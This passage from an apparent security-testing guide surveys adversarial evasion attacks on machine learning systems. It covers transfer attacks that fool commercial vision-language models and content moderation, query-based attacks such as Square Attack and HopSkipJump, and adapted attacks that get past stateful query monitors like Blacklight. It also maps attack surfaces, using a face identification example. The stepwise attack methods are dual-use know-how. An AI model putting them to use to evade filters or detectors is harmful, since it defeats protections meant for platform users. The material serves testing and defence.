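Knowledge of the features matters most where outsiders can't guess them. Demontis and colleagues assume that even their black-box attacker knows the features. This assumption is harmless for images, where the features are pixels, but strong for a malware or fraud detector. In the toy filter, an attacker who doesn't know about the first feature can lower the score by only 0.5ε, so they need an ε above 0.2, twice as much as before. A real attacker may also waste effort on features that the target ignores.

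### Using several substitutes

An attacker who doesn't know which substitute is closest to the target can use several and look for a change to the input that fools them all. Such a change is more likely to exploit a weakness that models share. An early test used Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service that the attackers knew nothing about. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that 57% of targeted examples made on one network misled the service, compared with 76% of those made on an ensemble of networks. Choosing the service's error was much harder than causing one. Only 18% of the ensemble's examples produced a label close to the one the attackers wanted.

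The benefit depends on how different the substitutes are. Think of each substitute's gradient as a shared part, which transfers, plus a part peculiar to that model. Averaging K gradients keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, give a bound for the variance that remains when an attacker averages over several crops of one image:

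σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the peculiar parts. With ten gradients, 10% of the variance remains if ρ is 0, and 55% if ρ is 0.5. The same arithmetic should apply to substitutes, so ten near-copies of one model would add little.

### Attacks on commercial vision-language models

The best current evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their makers keep the parameters secret, but anyone can download CLIP models, which turn images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are similar when the content is similar. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses three CLIP models as substitutes. The attacker takes an ordinary image and a second image showing what the target should report instead. At each of 300 steps,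 the method crops a random part of the first image, enlarges it, and changes its pixels slightly so that its embedding moves closer to that of the second image on all three substitutes. Each pixel value may change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the method doesn't query the target.

The random crops are essential. Without them, the altered image matched the second image best on the substitute models but fooled the commercial models least, because it was overfitted to the substitutes.

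To measure success, Li and colleagues had the commercial model describe both the altered image and the second image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. They also labelled each image with several keywords by hand and checked how many of them appeared in the description. On 100 images, the results were:

| Target | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All keywords |
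| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |

The threshold of 0.3 is lenient, since the judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar". In a larger run with 1,000 images, the success rate on GPT-4o was 87% at a threshold of 0.3, 40% at 0.6 and 6% at 0.9. The measure is still somewhat selective, because an older attack called AttackVLM scored no more than 2% on it. The headline figure is best read as the share of images for which the model's description moved at least to the general theme the attacker wanted. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants a content filter to miss an image.

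Newer models resist this attack better in some cases, but researchers have also improved the attack. Zhao and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that the target's gradient was not the only one that was hard to match. From one step to the next, the gradients of the substitutes themselves pointed in almost unrelated directions, because a small shift of the crop changed them completely. Averaging over ten crops per step helped, as did using several related images as the goal. They tested the old and new versions on models from 2026, again with 100 image pairs and a limit of 16 brightness steps:

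| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttackVLM | 0–2% | 1–3% | 1–2% |
| Li and colleagues | 40% | 40% | 85% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| Zhao and colleagues, with two substitutes of other types | 73% | 75% | 99% |

The Claude models were the hardest targets in 2025, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the easiest of these three. The two papers used different judges, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain so large a change. A test result for one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the next version. Results also depend on how much the attack may change the image. With a limit of 4 brightness steps, every attack that Zhao and colleagues tried was weak against the two GPT-6 models.

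In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement without changing the substitutes. Earlier attacks compared images using only the last layer of each CLIP model, while theirs used several of the later layers. With the same three CLIP models, Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 36.2% of the time on average across ten commercial models, while the new attack succeeded 77.1% of the time. On GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 29.1% to 77.2%. The new attack also got unsafe images past content moderation.

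More reasoning is not a reliable defence. Nie and colleagues found that it sometimes made the attack more effective. Zhao and colleagues saw OpenAI's reasoning model o3 detect suspicious marks in some images and still give the answer the attacker wanted. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning happens in text, after the vision component has misread the image.

These attacks also work outside the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude models mentioning elephants when they describe an altered picture of a pizza. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such an attack succeeds.

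### Consequences for testing

Rate limits offer little protection against these attacks. They can slow down an attacker who trains a substitute on the target's answers, although Papernot and colleagues note that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. They do nothing against an attacker who downloads the substitutes, because that attacker's first query already contains the adversarial input. A provider who allowed each user one image a day would still face the success rates in the tables above. Testers should therefore include a transfer attack even when the query budget is close to zero.

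The bigger danger is underestimating the success rate by testing with a weak attack. A tester who had tried only AttackVLM on GPT-4o would have reported 2%, when the true figure was at least 95%. The choice of substitute models can matter just as much. When Li and colleagues removed one of their three CLIP models, the success rate fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Removing a different one hurt the attack on GPT-4o most. No single substitute was best for every target, and a tester could not have known in advance which one was essential.

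Old attacks can also make newer models look more robust than they are. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) ran an earlier attack, with a single substitute, on small OpenAI models. It succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but only 33% and 47% of the time on GPT-5 Nano and Mini. The newer models may well be more robust, but the results for GPT-5.4 show how much of such an improvement can disappear once someone updates the attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) blames weak transfer to commercial models on the larger gap between substitute and target, and uses ensembles and varied inputs to compensate. Anyone testing a commercial system should use at least these two techniques.

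A tester who has the target's parameters should run both a direct attack and a transfer attack, since either can miss something. Papernot and colleagues compared the two on digit classifiers that they had hardened by including adversarial examples in the training:

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success of direct attack | Success from a substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
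| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attacker with less knowledge did better. This should not happen if the direct attack is effective, so it is a sign of gradient masking, in which the defence only hides the target's useful gradients. The substitute still had useful gradients. In the last row, the transfer attack found only about a third of the errors that the direct attack did. All of these attacks took a single step, so a stronger direct attack would probably have found more.

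A tester reporting a transfer test should name the substitutes, the data they were trained on, the attack method and its date, and state how close the substitutes were to the target. Closeness is hard to measure from outside, and the trackpad experiment suggests that how often the two models give the same answer is a weak guide to it. A tester with the target's parameters can compute the cosine between the two models' gradients, which takes little time and doesn't require running an attack. A tester without them can at least try the same adversarial examples on another model of the target's type that is known to be vulnerable and was not one of the substitutes. If the examples fail there too, a low success rate on the target is no evidence of robustness.

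## Attacks built by querying the system

Transfer attacks fail when the substitute isn't similar enough to the target. An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a substitute, because the target's answers show which changes to the input help the attack. Vassilev and colleagues divide query-based attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label.

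### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees the toy spam filter's score can work out its weights, as described earlier. On a deep network, the same idea gives the gradient at one input: raise one value slightly, then lower it slightly, and compare the scores. This method is called finite differences:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here L is the loss, which the attacker calculates from the scores, h is a small step, and eᵢ means that only the i-th input value changes. Estimating the gradient takes two queries per input value, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, takes 301,056 queries. That gives the attacker the gradient at one point, so ten steps of projected gradient descent would take about three million queries.

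A much cheaper method is to change all the values at once in a random direction u and see how the loss responds. The attacker repeats this for n directions and adds them up, giving each direction a weight according to its effect:

g ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ { [L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ)] / 2σ } · uⱼ

where σ is the size of the change. With 50 directions, a step costs 100 queries.

When n is much smaller than the number of input values d, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is only about √(n/d), which here is 0.018. By the formula for transferred attacks, a step in the estimated direction has about 1.8% of the effect of a step along the true gradient. But the estimate needs only 0.03% as many queries as the full estimate, so each query has about 55 times as much effect. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that NES,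 a well-known attack of this kind, typically needs about 900 queries to make an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier output a chosen wrong class.

### Square Attack

Some score-based attacks estimate no gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting the colour values in each stripe up or down by the full ε at random.
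2. Choose a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the whole square to either the original values plus ε or the original values minus ε.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label changes.

The test used 1,000 photographs and three standard image classifiers, with an ε of about 13 brightness steps and a limit of 10,000 queries. The successful attacks took 197, 73 and 31 queries on average, and at most 0.3% of attacks failed. On the third classifier the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

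The squares matter because these networks process images in small patches of neighbouring pixels. Changing the same number of scattered values instead, each with its own random sign, raised the average number of queries on the ResNet-50 classifier from 73 to 401.

Square Attack is also useful to testers who have the model's parameters, because gradient masking doesn't affect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried it on a digit classifier whose gradients were known to mislead attacks within an L2 budget. At ε = 2.5, the classifier's robust accuracy was 69.2% after one run of projected gradient descent, 36.0% after 100 runs from different starting points, and 2.4% after one run of Square Attack.

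### Attacks that see only the label

If the toy filter returns only "blocked" or "not blocked", the attacker learns nothing from small changes to the message (1, 1, 1), because it stays blocked. The attacker first has to find the boundary between the two labels. They can run a binary search between the blocked message and one that gets through, such as (0, 0, 0), repeatedly testing the midpoint. The boundary on that line is at (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), where the score is 0.

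There, even a tiny change can change the decision. Raising the first or third feature gets the message blocked, and raising the second doesn't. The attacker now knows the signs of all three weights, which is enough to use the fast gradient sign method.

Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind, follows the boundary by trial and error:

1. Start from an image that the model already gives a wrong label, such as random noise or a photograph of something else.
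2. Take a small random step, combined with a small step towards the original image.
3. Query the model. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the image is close enough to the original.

The original version needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. One reason is that it learns nothing from the steps it discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, fixed this by using every answer to estimate a direction. Their attack also starts from a misclassified image. Each round then has three steps:

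1. Use a binary search between the current image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Query many slightly altered copies of that point, each moved in a random direction u. Average the directions, counting those that gave a wrong label as positive and the others as negative.
3. Move the image in the resulting direction, halving the step until the label is wrong.

In symbols, the estimate in the second step is

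g ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where B is the number of copies, δ is the size of the change, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the fourth round uses 200 copies.

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. The table converts their median L2 distances into the typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value, in brightness steps out of 255:

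| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 24 | 21 | 1.8 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 57 | 54 | 27 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 47 | 25 | 7.2 |

### How many queries attackers need now

Vassilev and colleagues write that recent methods can evade classifiers with relatively few queries, "typically less than 1000". The table suggests that this holds mainly for attackers who will accept any wrong label. After 1,000 queries, the images from HopSkipJump's targeted attacks were still heavily altered.

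For untargeted attacks, 1,000 queries is now a generous allowance. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, save queries by choosing a better starting point. Their label-only attack begins with a pattern based on how coarse and fine detail are distributed in the image, which costs no queries. It then flips the sign of the change in connected patches and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. They tested it on 200 images and ResNet-50, with an ε of about 13 brightness steps, and compared it with ADBA, the strongest earlier attack in their tests:

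| Query limit | Liu and colleagues' attack | ADBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 55% | 22.5% |
| 100 | 66% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 99% |

With a limit of 1,000 queries, half of the successful attacks took 36 or fewer. Liu and colleagues also attacked image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, and report that 10 to 20 queries were usually enough.

However, their figures for HopSkipJump look too low. They report a success rate of 21% after 5,000 queries, but in Chen and colleagues' own L∞ tests on the same type of network, the median change after that many queries was only about 4 brightness steps, so well over half of those attacks would have met the perturbation budget. Attacks probably perform worse when rival researchers run them than when their inventors do. A tester who runs an attack from a software library should first check that it reproduces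 the published results on an undefended model.

Other recent work combines queries with substitute models. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, use gradients from substitutes to suggest promising directions and the target's labels to correct them, so even a mediocre substitute can help an attacker. They report that this takes fewer queries than 11 earlier methods.

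### What a rate limit achieves

Suppose a service allows each account 60 queries an hour. An attack that takes 1,000 queries then lasts about 17 hours, and an attacker with ten accounts can finish it in under two. The same arithmetic for the other attacks gives:

| | Queries | One account | Ten accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One full gradient by finite differences | 301,056 | 209 days | 21 days |
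| Boundary Attack, original version | 100,000 | 69 days | 7 days |
| HopSkipJump, long run | 20,000 | 14 days | 33 hours |
| Typical upper figure from NIST | 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Square Attack on ResNet-50, average | 73 | 73 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues' attack on ResNet-50, median | 36 | 36 minutes | 4 minutes |

A limit of 60 queries an hour would have stopped most attackers from using the early methods, but it hardly slows down the newest ones. Many services also allow far more. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, enough for 1,000 queries in about half a minute. The extra queries needed to get around a defence cost only $1 to $18, according to Feng and colleagues.

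These times are for one adversarial example. Someone who wants to get a thousand different images past a filter has to repeat the attack a thousand times, unless one change works on many images. A rate limit may therefore protect better against mass abuse than against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

### When some queries cost more than others

Counting all queries equally makes sense for a service that labels holiday photographs. It makes less sense for a content filter, where an attacker may lose their account after uploading too many forbidden images. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count flagged queries separately, meaning those that the system classifies as bad. The attacker's total cost is

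cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure because at least half of their queries land on the wrong side of the boundary. This is partly because they use binary search, which takes about 14 queries to find the boundary to within one ten-thousandth of the distance, and about half of those queries get flagged.

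Debenedetti and colleagues compare this with a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor. Similarly, an attacker can start from an image that the filter accepts and move towards the forbidden one in tiny steps. This takes up to 10,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one. An attacker who can accept two flags can take at most 100 large steps and then 100 small ones, for a total of about 200 queries.

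They redesigned several attacks along these lines. The table gives the median number of queries the attacks needed to reduce the typical change to about 6.6 brightness steps on ResNet-50. To simulate a filter, they counted a query as flagged whenever the model gave it the original label.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
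| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| OPT, redesigned | about 1.7 million | 686 |

The four existing attacks rank in the same order by total queries and by flagged queries. Redesigning OPT moves it from last place to first on flagged queries but greatly increases its total. From these figures, the redesigned attack is better than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query is more than about 6,300 times worse for the attacker than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that it is 1,000 to 10,000 times worse, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, so either attack could be better. They also doubt that their L2 attacks are practical.

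The redesign works much better for RayS, a label-only attack for L∞ budgets. Debenedetti and colleagues tried both versions on a commercial detector of sexual content, allowing a visible change of 32 brightness steps. The redesign increased the number of queries from 225 to 311 but reduced the number flagged from 172 to 79. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta did at the time, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25.

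A rule about violations can therefore protect a filter better than a rate limit does. An attacker with ten accounts can finish in under two hours when each account is limited to 60 queries an hour, but HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would use up 137 accounts at seven violations each. The rule doesn't help a system with no forbidden class, such as a road sign classifier, and it has little effect on a transfer attack that succeeds at the first attempt.

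### Watching for runs of similar queries

Most query attacks send many slightly different versions of the same input, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing past queries and checking for these near-duplicates. The system kept a separate history for each account, so attackers could avoid detection by spreading their queries over several accounts.

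*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) closed this gap with one store for all users. It rounds an image's pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping segments and computes a hash of each, a short code that doesn't reveal the segment. It keeps a small selection of these codes as the image's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares more than a set proportion of its codes with an earlier one, Blacklight rejects the query. Li, Shan and colleagues report that it detected most attacks within 2 to 6 queries and Boundary Attack within 40 on average. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded.

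Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight stopped the standard attacks, and then got past it with adapted ones. They noticed that each rejection tells the attacker something about what the defence considers similar. Their method has two parts:

1. **Adapt.** Send test queries with random changes of different sizes, and find the smallest size that the system usually accepts.
2. **Resample.** Run the attack with changes of that size. Whenever the system rejects a query, draw another random change and try again.

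Larger changes make the gradient estimates less accurate, so the attack usually needs more queries, but it still works. Against Blacklight, with a limit of 100,000 queries, the success rates and average query counts were:

| Attack | Output used | Unadapted | Adapted, CIFAR-10 | Adapted, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES (chosen label) | Scores | 0% | 99% (1,540 queries) | 100% (10,551) |
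| Square Attack | Scores | 0% | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump (chosen label) | Label | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| SurFree | Label | 0% | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 0% | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

ImageNet's photographs are larger than CIFAR-10's and fall into a thousand classes. The attacks also worked against three other defences of this type, including one for malware.

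Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold so that it caught more queries, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The share of innocent queries it rejected also rose, from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with a million innocent queries a day, that would increase false alarms from 2,000 to 9,000 a day. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) argue that all defences of this kind face a trade-off between detection and false alarms.

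Several papers responding to the adapted attacks report defenses that withstand them. *AdvQDet* (2024) uses a trained neural network instead of hashes to compare images. It reports detecting six of the adapted attacks within three queries on average and cutting their success rate to 0%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting graph. It also reports strong protection.

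Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, combine a stricter, partly random similarity check with a check for patterns in the model's scores over time. Such patterns appear during an attack because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. Successive images from a security camera also look alike, but their scores should show no such pattern. Blacklight, at its default settings, raised an alarm on 96 to 100 of 100 sequences of camera images. The new system raised no alarms on these sequences and still caught all the attack sequences in the same experiment.

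Lee and colleagues have weaker evidence that their defence stops adapted attacks. They ran adapted versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack on 20 images from each of two datasets, and none succeeded against their similarity check within 50,000 queries. But in the same test, both attacks also failed every time against the original Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. The attacks were evidently less effective as Lee and colleagues ran them, so their failure against the new defence doesn't prove much. Lee and colleagues also didn't test the adapted score-based attacks, which had done best against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet combined.

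Attacks that need very few queries are also a problem for these defences. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. Query monitoring probably still makes attacks harder for many attackers, but the evidence doesn't justify treating it as a substitute for a robust model. A provider who relies on it should have testers attack the system with monitoring on, using attacks adapted to the monitoring, and measure false alarms on realistic traffic. For a camera system, that traffic has to include long runs of nearly identical images.

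### What each kind of output gives an attacker

With **scores**, an attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. Hiding them used to be an effective defense. In 2019, HopSkipJump's median L∞ change on ResNet-50 was still slightly above 13 brightness steps after 1,000 queries, while Square Attack needed 73 queries on average to succeed with a change of about that size. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack now takes 180 queries on average, with a limit of 3,000. The two tests used different images, but they suggest that an untargeted attack now needs only about two and a half times as many queries when the scores are hidden.

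Rounding the scores is a weaker defense. If the toy filter rounded its score to one decimal place, an attacker who changed a feature by 0.01 would usually see no difference in the score. But the attacker could make larger changes, as Square Attack already does by using the full perturbation budget at every step.

**A label** shows which side of the decision boundary an input is on. That is enough for every decision-based attack above, and a useful system can hardly avoid revealing it. Even when a filter returns no message, attackers learn its decision if they can check whether the post appeared.

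Feng and colleagues showed that a rejection reveals how the defence measures similarity. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) also attributes their success to the rejection signal. A provider could return a plausible answer instead of openly rejecting the query, but then every false alarm would risk giving an innocent user a wrong answer without warning.

An attacker can use a delay as a rough score. If a system sends uncertain inputs to a slower model or a human reviewer, as the phishing detector described earlier did, a longer wait suggests that the input is close to the decision boundary. How much this helps an attacker depends on the system and on how much response times vary for other reasons. Testers can easily measure this by recording the response time of every query and checking whether it is related to the model's confidence.

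## Finding every point where an attacker can reach the system's input

In the attacks described so far, an input goes straight into a model and the attacker reads the answer. In a deployed system, the input usually takes a longer route. A camera or web form captures it, other software crops or converts it, and the system may add data from other companies before passing it to the model. The system then compares the model's score with a threshold, a person may review the case, and the system may log the result. The attack surface is every point on this route where an attacker can influence the input or learn from the output.

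Researchers often test the model alone, partly because companies seldom open their systems to outsiders. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real attackers face a whole system. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers. The upper layers block mass attacks, partly without machine learning, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also responds after a delay, so a spammer may not know what triggered the response.

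### Listing the entry points

A tester can build the list in four steps:

1. Take one real decision and trace every piece of data that influenced it back to its origin.
2. Mark each place where someone could put data in. Include sensors, uploads, programming interfaces, third-party data and stored records that the system compares new inputs with.
3. Mark each place where information about the result comes out, including error messages, response times, reviewers' decisions and logs.
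4. For each entry point, write down who can write to it, what they see in return, how often they can try, which changes are feasible, and what is public about the part behind it.

The people who can write to an entry point may include customers, partner companies, data suppliers, employees and passers-by. For example, anyone can change the input of a road sign classifier by putting a sticker on a sign.

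The feedback attackers get from the system matters a great deal. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed documented attacks and found that attackers commonly start by finding a source of feedback that allows unlimited queries. The feedback can come through a different channel from the input. In the ProofPoint case, the input was an email and the scores were in the email headers.

Testers should add up the number of tries allowed across all entry points that lead to the same model. If an app allows 5 attempts a day and a partner interface allows 1,000, an attacker with access to both has 1,005. The number of queries is only part of the effort an attack takes, though. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last,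 while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Public information includes manuals, patents, conference talks, open-source licence notices and any model file inside a downloadable app. It also includes anything an outsider could confirm with a few test inputs, as the researchers did with Gmail's file-type model.

The answers determine which attacker to imitate. If the attacker can download the component or read it from a device, the test should be white-box for that component. If they know the original model, the features or similar training data, it should be gray-box, and the test plan should list exactly what they know. Otherwise black-box is enough. The tester should get the same output detail and number of queries as the attacker would. If an answer is unknown, it seems safest to assume the one that helps the attacker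 most until someone has checked.

### A hypothetical example: remote face identification

Suppose a company lets customers unlock their accounts by showing their face. Customers record a video in a phone app or upload one to a website. The software picks a clear frame, crops and shrinks the face, and compares it with a gallery of 200,000 reference images taken from identity documents. If the best match scores above a threshold, the system unlocks that person's account. If it scores just below, a human reviews it. The company built the matching model by fine-tuning a public one. Partner companies can also submit videos through an interface that returns the score.

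The system and all the answers in this table are hypothetical:

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What they see in return | How often | Feasible changes | What is public | Attacker to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene in front of the camera | Any app user | Accepted or rejected | 5 a day per account | Glasses, make-up, masks, screens, lighting | Original model | Gray-box, label only |
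| Camera feed inside the phone | Users who control the phone's software | Accepted or rejected | 5 a day per account | Any pixel in any frame | Original model, app code | Gray-box, label only |
| Video upload | Any website user | Accepted or rejected, response time | 20 a day per account | Any pixel, file format, compression | Original model, upload rules | Gray-box, label and timing |
| Partner interface | Partners' staff, anyone with a stolen key | Score of the best match | 1,000 a day per partner | Any pixel, file format, compression | Original model, interface manual | Gray-box with scores |
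| Reference gallery | New customers | Enrolled or rejected | Once per document | Any photo on a forged document | Photo rules, accepted documents | Gray-box on the matcher, black-box on the document check |
| Log | No one outside (support staff can read it) | Exact scores | Unlimited | None | Nothing | Employee with scores |

The scene and the camera feed need separate rows because they allow different changes. Someone in front of the lens needs a disguise that works from several angles and in changing light. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which a team from the research organisation MITRE misled a commercial face identification service by physical means. The team combined this with ordinary hacking techniques, such as finding valid accounts.

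An attacker who controls the phone can bypass its camera. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* records a real fraud in which attackers used a virtual camera app to feed a generated video into a face check. They impersonated the victim in a tax system and sent invoices to supposed clients. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports a similar demonstration against mobile identity checks. The demonstration comes from iProov, which sells identity verification and so has a commercial interest in the threat. The point is still sound, because a tester who only holds masks and photographs in front of a phone would miss this attack.

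The software that shrinks the image also affects the result. Suppose it replaces each block of 4 × 4 pixels with their average. If an attack changes every pixel by 8 brightness steps, up or down at random, the changes within a block mostly cancel out, leaving a typical change of 8/√16 = 2 steps. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can shift all 16 pixels in a block in the same direction, which keeps the full change of 8 steps. A test that feeds ready-cropped faces into the model misses both effects.

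An attacker can also combine entry points from different rows. A dishonest partner can use the scores from the partner interface to develop an adversarial example, then inject it into the phone's camera feed, where a single attempt may be enough to unlock an account. The tester should therefore examine pairs of entry points as well as single ones, checking whether an attacker could develop an attack through one and carry it out through the other.

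The size of the gallery creates another risk. Suppose the matcher confuses two strangers only once in a million comparisons, and these errors are independent. With 200,000 people in the gallery, a stranger's face would match at least one of them about 18% of the time. An attacker who doesn't care whose account they get into may not need an adversarial example. Testing the matcher on pairs of faces would not reveal this unless the tester also calculated the chance of a false match across the whole gallery.

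### When the attacker supplies the reference image

The case of ID.me, a company that checks identities online, shows why the gallery belongs in the table. According to PromptRiskDB, a fraudster combined stolen personal details with photos of himself in wigs to get fake driving licences. He uploaded these with a selfie, and the system matched the selfie to the photo on the licence. He was sentenced to 6.75 years in prison for this and a related fraud (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*).

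Accounts of the scale differ. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reports at least 78 claims, about 68 of them successful, and a loss of roughly $900,000. PromptRiskDB gives at least 180 claims and $3.4 million.

The system failed because it accepted a forged document as proof of the man's identity. The face comparison may have worked perfectly, since both pictures showed the same man. Testing the system with small changes to selfies would not have revealed this weakness, and a more accurate face matcher would not have fixed it. NIST lists fake driving licences among the threats to identity proofing and enrolment.

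It is debatable whether adding a false reference image counts as evasion, but it is reasonable to treat the image as an input supplied in advance, because the attacker submits it through a normal entry point and it doesn't alter the model's parameters. An employee who swaps an existing customer's photo in the database, however, is tampering with the system itself. That attack belongs in an ordinary security test, but the tester should still record it so that somebody covers it.

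### Which changes are feasible

An attacker can usually change each pixel of an image file independently. Programs, documents and database records are less flexible. For example, changing a random byte in a malware file may stop it from running.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish between the feature space, which contains the numbers a model processes, and the problem space, which contains the real objects. A gradient attack produces a new set of numbers. The attacker then needs a real object that has those numbers, and there may not be one. Pierazzi and colleagues give four kinds of constraint on such an object:

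- Available transformations: what the attacker can add, remove or edit.
- Preserved semantics: what the object must still do. Malware must still do its damage, for example.
- Plausibility: whether the object looks normal to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change survives steps such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Real changes also have side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the altered object as

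φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here z is the original object, T is the alteration, and φ is the step that turns an object into features. x is the original features, δ is the intended change to them, and η is the side effect. In the toy spam filter, suppose the attacker rewords a message to lower the first feature by 0.3. That alone would reduce the score from 0.1 to −0.05 and get the message through. But if the new wording also raises the third feature by 0.4, the score is 0.03 and the filter still blocks the message.

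Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object, such as a file, can exist only if an attack also exists in the feature space under the corresponding constraints. So a tester who could show that no permitted change to the features fools the model would not need to build any real files. This is hard to use in practice because a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists, and even a proof doesn't rule out real attacks if the tester's constraints are stricter than the attacker's.

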